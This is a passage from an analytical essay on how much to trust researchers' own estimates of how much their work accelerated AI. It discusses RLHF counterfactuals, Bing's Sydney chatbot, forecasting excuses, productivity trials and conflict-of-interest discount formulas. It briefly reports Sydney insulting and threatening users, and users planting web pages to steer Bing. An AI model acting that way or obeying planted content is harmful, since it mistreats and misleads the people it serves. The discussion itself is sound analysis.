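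The claim that rivals would have developed a method is harder to test when it is paired with the claim that a substitute would have worked as well. Christiano thought other laboratories would have developed RLHF, and that if they did not, it would most likely be because cruder methods worked just as well. His view therefore fits both a rival that builds RLHF and one that succeeds without it. According to one commenter under his post, Google had not used RLHF for the early 2022 version of its chatbot LaMDA. This counts against the idea that every rival was about to adopt RLHF, but it supports the idea that they didn't need to.

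Both halves of Christiano's position would be in doubt if a capable company tried hard to build a chatbot without RLHF and ended up with something it could not sell. Habryka thought this had just happened.

### Bing as a test of doing without RLHF

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users called it Sydney, after an internal code name, and it insulted and threatened some of them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka inferred that Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. If they were right, Microsoft needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell.

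Christiano had relied on comparisons between two OpenAI models in which RLHF appeared to bring only a modest improvement. Another commenter, who admitted to being fairly uninformed, suggested that RLHF might add little to a chatbot's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones, which companies care about most when deciding whether to release it. Gwern made the related point that an average score on ordinary questions is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of hostile users try to make a chatbot misbehave.

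But Bing was a poor test of Christiano's claim, for several reasons:

- Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. Habryka was relying on Gwern's guess.
- Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while LaMDA and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which also lacked RLHF, did not.
- Bing could search the web, and some users deliberately published pages for it to find, in the hope of steering its behaviour. ChatGPT had no such weakness at the time.
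- Bing ran on a different underlying model. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that this was GPT-4, while ChatGPT had launched on a model from the GPT-3.5 series.

Habryka was somewhat sceptical that poor training data was the explanation, though he accepted it was plausible. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing with more supervised training and no RLHF, the chatbot would still fail in substantially more catastrophic ways than ChatGPT did.

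Habryka's offer to bet is a good sign, because it gave his critics a chance to profit if he was wrong. But nobody could have settled the bet as he worded it. It had no deadline and no definition of a catastrophic failure, and it depended on training choices that Microsoft did not have to reveal. Microsoft also had a third option that the bet did not mention. Within days it limited conversations to five exchanges, since Sydney tended to go wrong in long ones. Outsiders also could not easily check Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix the chatbot.

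A fair test would start with copies of one model. One team would train its copy to imitate good answers, another would train on the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and a third would use RLHF, all with the same number of hours of human work. Users and hostile testers would try the resulting models through the same interface without knowing which was which. Before the test, both sides of the dispute would write down how large a gap would count against the claim that the substitutes work "nearly as well" as RLHF. The test should also record how long each team took, because a substitute that arrived 18 months later would still have delayed the product.

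Ouyang and colleagues had already run part of this test for their 2022 paper on InstructGPT. Their contractors preferred the RLHF version to a version of the same size trained only to imitate good answers, but this did not show whether a company could have sold the imitation-only version.

Later research partly supports both sides. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's RLHF models, 65% of the time. This supports Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. But the model responded safely to only 80% of 30 sensitive requests. A company with millions of users could not accept that failure rate, so the result also supports Habryka's view that RLHF mattered most for preventing bad answers.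 However, very few of the 1,000 examples were about safety, and more of them might have helped.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how to train a model directly on human ratings of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024, along with supervised training and a step that selected the best of several answers. So a leading company could build a competitive chatbot without the reinforcement learning in RLHF, but it still relied on people's preferences, the central idea of Christiano's 2017 paper.

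All of these substitutes came after RLHF and benefited from it. Rafailov and colleagues derived their method from the mathematics of RLHF, and by 2023 developers knew what a good chatbot looked like. Christiano's claim depends on whether OpenAI would have found a substitute by November 2022 if nobody had worked on RLHF. The later evidence shows only that substitutes are possible.

### Excuses for failed forecasts

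Even a well-designed test does little good if the people it proves wrong can explain the result away. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and questioned many of the experts again once the outcomes were known. Those whose forecasts had failed were more likely than the others to use a few recurring defences, and they often changed their minds less than they should have. His list of defences applies easily to arguments about acceleration. The examples here are invented, except the first, which is close to what people wrote about Bing.

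| Defence | How it might sound in a dispute about acceleration |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the test were not met | "Microsoft trained Bing badly, so it tells us nothing about RLHF." |
| Something unexpected interfered | "The rival would have had it by 2020 if the pandemic hadn't closed its office." |
| Almost right | "The rival's version was nearly working when management cancelled it." |
| Wrong only on timing | "They got there in the end, just three years later than I said." |
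| Nobody can predict such things | "AI is too chaotic for anyone to say what would have happened." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It was safer to overestimate our rivals than to underestimate them." |
| An unlikely outcome happened | "I said 80%, so this must have been the other 20%." |

Any of these objections can be true. One way to tell a fair objection from an excuse is to ask whether the person raising it would have done so if the result had gone the other way. If Sydney had been charming and reliable, people who now say that Bing was too different from ChatGPT to count would have had to reject that evidence too, and Habryka would have had to accept it as evidence against his view. The objection about Microsoft's training deserves some weight in any case, because the commenter who made it pointed to a separate symptom, the repetition, that other models without RLHF did not show.

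"Wrong only on timing" is a much worse excuse here than in most arguments, because acceleration is a matter of timing. In the earlier example, a technique makes AI progress 2% faster until a rival catches up. If the rival needs four years instead of the expected one, the direct effect is about 29 days instead of 7, so the timing error makes the estimate too low by a factor of four.

Readers can easily check the excuse of bad luck when an expert has made many forecasts. An expert who gives ten independent forecasts, each at 80%, should expect about two to fail. If the 80% estimates were right, the chance of six or more failing would be under 1%. Few AI researchers have published ten forecasts about their own work, so readers usually can't apply this check.

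A failed forecast should also make its author less confident in similar forecasts. Someone who was 90% sure that rivals were close, and then learns that none had started, should be much less sure of the next claim about rivals. Christiano met part of this standard when he called his forecast about debate a "big miscalculation" and did not claim that he had been wrong only about timing.

### Comparing self-estimates with measurements

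People can badly misjudge what would have happened otherwise, even when they have just done the work and have little reason to deceive themselves. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025: *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

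Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer.

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time would have guessed that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8). On average, the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were judging work they had recently finished, in projects they had contributed to for years. It is much harder for a researcher to judge what AI would look like if they had spent 2017–2020 on something else.

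The first trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were about 4% faster, with a margin from 15% faster to 9% slower.

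METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on any one task. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The slowdown found in the 2025 trial applies to the tools of early 2025, but the trial is still good evidence that people can be confidently wrong about what would have happened without AI.

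AI companies now publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. These figures concern what AI tools do for a laboratory today, while a self-assessment concerns what one person's past work did, so they cannot confirm or refute Christiano's "few days". They are useful here because they show how much an estimate of acceleration depends on what people choose to measure.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In a securities filing the next month, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

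None of these numbers measures how much faster the research went. Suppose programming takes up a third of a research project and AI removes 90% of that time. The project still needs 70% of its original time, so it runs about 1.4 times as fast, even if the amount of code has grown 45-fold. The filing was also written for investors, who like to hear that a company's product makes its own staff more productive.

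Google DeepMind looked directly at the pace of its own AI progress and found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements can both be true, for example if progress would otherwise have slowed down, but the interview alone would give a reader a very different impression from the index.

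Researchers assessing their own work also have to choose what to measure. They can report how many products use a technique, how much computing it took or how many days it saved. These measures can lead to different conclusions, and only the number of days saved measures acceleration.

### Records made at the time

Emails, plans and old blog posts show what people expected before they knew how things would turn out. Hindsight can't alter these records the way it can alter an author's memory of a project. However, they can't show what would have happened without a researcher's work.

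Records could settle one question in the dispute about RLHF. Habryka recalled, though not with certainty, that Christiano had once thought RLHF unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck. Part of the argument had taken place online, so Habryka suggested going back through their old comments. Those would show whether Christiano had predicted a small commercial effect. If he had, ChatGPT's success would count against his judgment to the extent that RLHF was responsible for it.

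Checking other parts of Christiano's account would require OpenAI's internal records. He writes that in mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him try RLHF on an older kind of language model, and that the result did not look promising enough to pursue. Radford went on to lead the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, so messages about the RLHF experiment might show whether people outside the safety team wanted RLHF for their own purposes. Christiano would have been easier to replace if they did than if he had to talk them into it.

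Lawsuits sometimes make such records public. The exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015, about seven months before they and others founded the company. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

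This is a claim about replaceability, and Altman made it before OpenAI existed, so he can't have invented it later to excuse what OpenAI had done. But the email doesn't show that he was right. He gave no date by which Google would have built such AI, so he left open whether a new competitor would speed it up by a week or five years. He was also proposing a project to a very rich man who was worried about Google, so he had a reason to make the argument whether or not he had thought it through.

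It also matters who chose the records. A researcher defending past work can quote the one cautious memo and leave out the enthusiastic ones, so old documents quoted to support a self-assessment are more convincing if outsiders can see the rest of the file. A complete set of messages from an ordinary month is better evidence than a few striking sentences from several years.

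## Putting a number on the discount

Readers have to decide how much to believe an author's self-assessment before they check it against predictions and records. Barrios and colleagues asked people how much less they believed a finding once they learned that its author had a conflict of interest.

### How much trust readers say they lose

In autumn 2023, Barrios and colleagues surveyed 469 leading economists, 777 other economists and 1,280 members of the American public. Each person read nine short descriptions of findings, seven of them in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. They then read a disclosure, such as a consulting fee from a company that would benefit from the finding, and chose one of seven answers about how it changed their trust. The researchers varied the details at random to measure the effect of each.

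The researchers counted "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% loss of trust, "seriously undermines" as 50% and "completely makes me distrust" as 100%. The first two figures are partly arbitrary. When the researchers had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, assign numbers to those two phrases, it gave 50% and 75%. The survey is therefore better for ranking conflicts of interest than for measuring how much each one reduces trust.

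On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust in the economics findings by 30%.

| What the disclosure revealed | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| An interested company paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| An interested company paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The author found that chief executives are underpaid, and was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
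| The company that supplied the data could review the paper and control its findings | −52% |
| The company that supplied the data had given up that right | +12% |
| The author had already written a book defending the same conclusion | −12% |

A fee a hundred times larger lowered trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that readers suspect motivated reasoning more than bribery, since a bigger bribe should work better.

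Economists lowered their trust by only about 5% when an author had a reputational stake in a finding because it agreed with the author's earlier book. The public lowered theirs by 19%, but did so even when the finding contradicted the book. Readers may discount too little for this kind of stake. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) lists scientists' commitment to their own findings among the causes of bias, and students in the lawsuit experiments became biased just from being given a side. When Christiano wrote about RLHF in 2023, his clearest stakes were his reputation and his view of himself.

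The large drop for data that a company could review matters when someone writes about their current employer. Readers should find out whether the laboratory could edit or block the account.

### From lost trust to lost value

The 30% is not yet the conflict-of-interest discount, because readers may have suspected a conflict before anyone told them about it. To separate the two, Barrios and colleagues use a formula that they adapted from Ioannidis. It needs four quantities:

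- π is the probability that a claim is true before anyone studies it.
- α is the chance that an unbiased study reports an effect that does not exist, usually 5%.
- β is the chance that an unbiased study misses a real effect, so 1 − β is the study's power to detect one.
- u is the bias, which Ioannidis defines as the share of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers report as findings anyway.

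If there is no bias, the probability that a reported finding is true is

P = (1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

The top line counts the true findings that studies report, and the bottom line counts all the findings they report. Bias adds some real effects that the study would have missed, and usually many more false ones:

P_b = [(1 − β)π + uβπ] / {(1 − β)π + uβπ + [α + (1 − α)u](1 − π)}

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the study has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

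| Bias (u) | Likelihood ratio of a reported finding | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even a small bias greatly weakens the evidence. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that the model discounts studies so heavily that none could ever be convincing. Ioannidis (2007) replied that he had not claimed this, but that bias limits how probable a finding can become, however good the study is otherwise. With a bias of 0.5 and a starting probability of 50%, that limit is 67%. Nobody has measured this bias for AI safety researchers, so the formula can't give a discount for them, but it shows how sensitive any discount is to the amount of bias.

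Next, Barrios and colleagues let λ stand for the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict of interest. Before the disclosure, readers trust a finding by a weighted average of the two probabilities:

P₀ = λP_b + (1 − λ)P

The disclosure lowers their trust from P₀ to P_b. If r is the fraction of trust lost, then

r = 1 − P_b / P₀

discount = 1 − P_b / P = r / [1 − λ(1 − r)]

In the 2024 version of the paper, Barrios and colleagues estimated λ at 59–65% from recent articles in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. This gave an average discount of 53%, so a paper with a conflict of interest was worth less than half as much as one without. In the 2025 revision, they examined more articles, used a narrower definition of a conflict, and lowered their estimate of λ to 39%. The average loss of trust barely changed, at 28%, but the discount fell to 39%.

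Barrios and colleagues measure a paper's value as the final probability divided by the starting one, so a paper that changes nobody's mind still has a value of 1. A paper "worth 61%" as much as an unbiased one therefore changes people's minds less than 61% as much. In the example above, an unbiased study raises the probability from 50% to 94%, a gain of 44 points. A study worth 61% as much would raise it to about 57%, a gain of only seven points. This report defines the discount as the share of evidential value lost, which would be about 83% here rather than 39%. The gap between those two figures is smaller for claims that start out less likely.

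### Whether readers discount by the right amount

The survey measures what readers think of conflicts of interest, so readers could be discounting too much or too little. Barrios and colleagues compared their results with measured bias, citing research on sponsored medical studies and *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021), which compares central-bank and academic economists.

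Using the central-bank figures, Barrios and colleagues calculated that a well-informed reader should trust a paper 16% less on learning that its authors worked at a central bank. In the closest case in the survey, where an author had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, readers' trust fell by about 15%. But the match depends on the value Barrios and colleagues chose for the bias, u. All the central-bank papers found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others, and they took the difference, 0.5, as u. Ioannidis defines u as the share of papers that would otherwise have found nothing but report an effect because of bias. By that definition u should be 1, because all the central-bank papers reported an effect. The calculated loss of trust is then 26%, which suggests that readers discount too little.

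The central-bank result is disputed. Critics showed that some of the differences stop being statistically significant if unusually large estimates get less weight. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied that they saw no reason to downweight those estimates, since most came from influential central-bank papers in respectable journals.

As another check, Barrios and colleagues put their survey questions to GPT-4 Omni and got answers similar to the economists'. In a commentary on the 2024 version, Stucke and Bentley doubt that this is a good benchmark because language models often give biased answers to qualitative questions. A model trained on people's writing may also just repeat people's opinions about conflicts of interest.

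A conflict of interest does not always produce a measurable bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle compared film reviews in newspapers and magazines whose owners also owned film studios. They found no sign that News Corp.'s outlets favoured 20th Century Fox films, or that Time Warner's favoured Warner Bros. films.

People may also discount less in practice than they say they do. *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with real reviewers at a medical journal. The reviewers believed they could correct for conflicts of interest, but disclosure had no effect on their ratings. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that the reviewers lacked clear guidance on how to use the information. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures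 Work?*, however, found that experts were less likely to recommend medical articles to family doctors when the articles disclosed conflicts. Barrios and colleagues put that reduction at 7–16.5%, well below the discount in their own survey, though they think the experts may have been afraid of offending powerful authors.

Economists in the survey were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own speciality. Financial economists trusted a paper on a trading strategy 15% less if its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, while economists who study competition between firms trusted it 36% less. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a highly paid expert witness for a private company, financial economists lowered their trust by 39% and competition economists by 23%.

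Specialists initially trusted findings in their own field at least as much as other economists did, which suggests they hadn't already expected more conflicts there. Barrios and colleagues conclude that specialists underestimate bias among their close peers because admitting it would mean admitting their own. But specialists could also be right that the bias is small. The groups were also small. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about a dozen competition economists read about the $1 million fee.

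If the pattern is real, AI safety researchers will probably judge one another's self-assessments too leniently, even though they are best placed to spot technical mistakes.

### A worked example

The formula treats each claim as either true or false, a simplification that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses. Work could have sped up AI by any length of time, so it is better to divide the possible lengths into ranges. The numbers in this example are invented and are not an estimate for Christiano or anyone else.

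Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a researcher's work brought powerful AI forward by less than a week, a 40% chance of one to eight weeks, and a 20% chance of more than eight. The researcher then writes that the work sped things up by "a few days". How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how likely the researcher was to write that in each of the three cases.

| True effect | Chance that a disinterested author writes "a few days" | Chance that an author with a stake writes it |
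|---|---|---|
| Under 1 week | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1–8 weeks | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Over 8 weeks | 0.05 | 0.3 |

To update, the reader multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance and divides by the total. For the author with a stake, the products are

0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

These add up to 0.62, so the probability of an effect under a week is 0.36 ÷ 0.62, or 58%. The other two probabilities are 32% and 10%. If the author had been disinterested, the probabilities would have been 78%, 20% and 2%.

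In both cases the most likely answer is "under a week", but a large effect is about four times as probable when the author has a stake. If we take the three ranges as 3, 30 and 100 days, the average effect is about 11 days for a disinterested author and 21 days for one with a stake.

Now suppose the author volunteers that the follow-up research meant to justify the project mostly failed. This says nothing directly about the speed-up, but it does help to show whether the author is candid. Before reading the estimate, the reader thinks an author with a stake is equally likely to be candid or biased. A candid one behaves like the disinterested author, while a biased one writes "a few days" with probability 1, 0.8 or 0.55, depending on the true effect. (Averaging the two gives the 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 in the table.)

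Suppose this admission has a likelihood ratio of 8, like the precise admission in the earlier example. The chance that the author is candid then rises from 33% to 80%, and the chance of an effect under a week rises from 58% to 72%. No admission of this kind can raise the second figure above 78%, because at best it shows that the author is as candid as someone with no stake.

A successful prediction can raise it further if the prediction is evidence about the effect itself. Suppose the author also predicts that records will show an unconnected laboratory building the same technique before the paper came out. Say the probability of finding such records is 0.6 if the effect was under a week, 0.3 if it was one to eight weeks, and 0.1 if it was longer. Finding them is then twice as likely under the shortest range as under the middle one, and six times as likely as under the longest.

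| What the reader knows | Under 1 week | 1–8 weeks | Over 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| An author with a stake writes "a few days" | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| The author also makes the admission | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| The records also confirm the prediction | 85% | 14% | 1% |

If a thorough search found no such records, the chance of an effect under a week would fall from 72% back to 58%, where it stood before the admission.

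### Changing the inputs

Since every input is a guess, readers should change them and see whether the conclusion survives.

| Change to the example | Chance of an effect under 1 week, from the author's word alone | With the admission and the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 85% |
| The reader starts at 20%, 40% and 40% | 36% | 73% |
| The reader starts at 60%, 30% and 10% | 75% | 92% |
| The admission has a likelihood ratio of 2, not 8 | 58% | 80% |
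| The records would turn up with probability 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4 | 58% | 76% |

The reader's starting belief matters more than the author's stake. Removing the stake would raise the first figure from 58% to 78%, while the two alternative starting beliefs would change it to 36% or 75%. Two people who disagree about a self-assessment may therefore trust its author equally. They could save time by comparing what they believed before reading it.

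### Errors in applying a discount

In the worked example, the chances for an author with a stake are meant to cover all of that author's stakes together. A researcher with shares in a laboratory usually also has a salary and friends there, and taking 39% off for each would leave 0.61³, or 23%, of the original value. Barrios and colleagues asked about one conflict at a time, so their survey doesn't support multiplying discounts. The stakes also overlap, since someone who already wants the laboratory to look good may not be much more biased for owning shares in it.

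Readers can also discount a judgment twice, first out of general suspicion and again when they see the disclosure. If they already expect 90% of people who write about their own laboratory work to have a stake, then by the formula a 39% discount would appear as only a 6% drop in trust at disclosure, because they had already allowed for most of it.

The opposite problem arises when other people repeat an estimate. Stucke and Bentley warn that a biased paper can shape later research by authors with no conflict of interest, and that readers of that research see no reason to discount it. If five independent writers quote one insider's "few days", readers still have only one estimate, and it needs the same discount as when the insider gave it.

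In Ioannidis's formula, even total bias only returns the probability to its starting point, so a discount alone is not evidence for the opposite claim. The probability should fall below the starting point only if authors are more likely to make the claim when it is false, and that needs separate evidence. Some people in the survey may have discounted too far. The discount for data that a company could review was 58%, which in the earlier example would leave readers at about 40%, below the starting probability of 50%.

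Discounting only opponents can distort a reader's estimate more than getting the size of the discount wrong. Suppose a critic with a stake says that the same researcher sped AI up by more than eight weeks. The critic's chances of saying this mirror the researcher's, at 0.3 if the true effect was under a week, 0.5 if it was one to eight weeks and 0.9 if it was longer. A reader who discounts both people, and hears nothing else, gives those three ranges probabilities of 41%, 38% and 21%, almost the same as at the start. A reader who discounts the researcher but treats the critic as disinterested, with chances of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8, ends up at 17%, 38% and 45%. The second reader now thinks an effect of more than eight weeks is the most likely, despite having no more evidence about AI than the first.

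Finally, figures for published papers don't carry over to forum posts. Barrios and colleagues told all their survey respondents that the findings came from high-quality articles in a highly reputable, peer-reviewed journal. A self-assessment on a forum usually has no data, no formal review and no method agreed in advance, so it is weaker evidence even if its author has no stake. Taking 39% off the weight of a journal article would still overrate the post. Comments can partly make up for this, as they did when Habryka and Christiano made each other state their assumptions.
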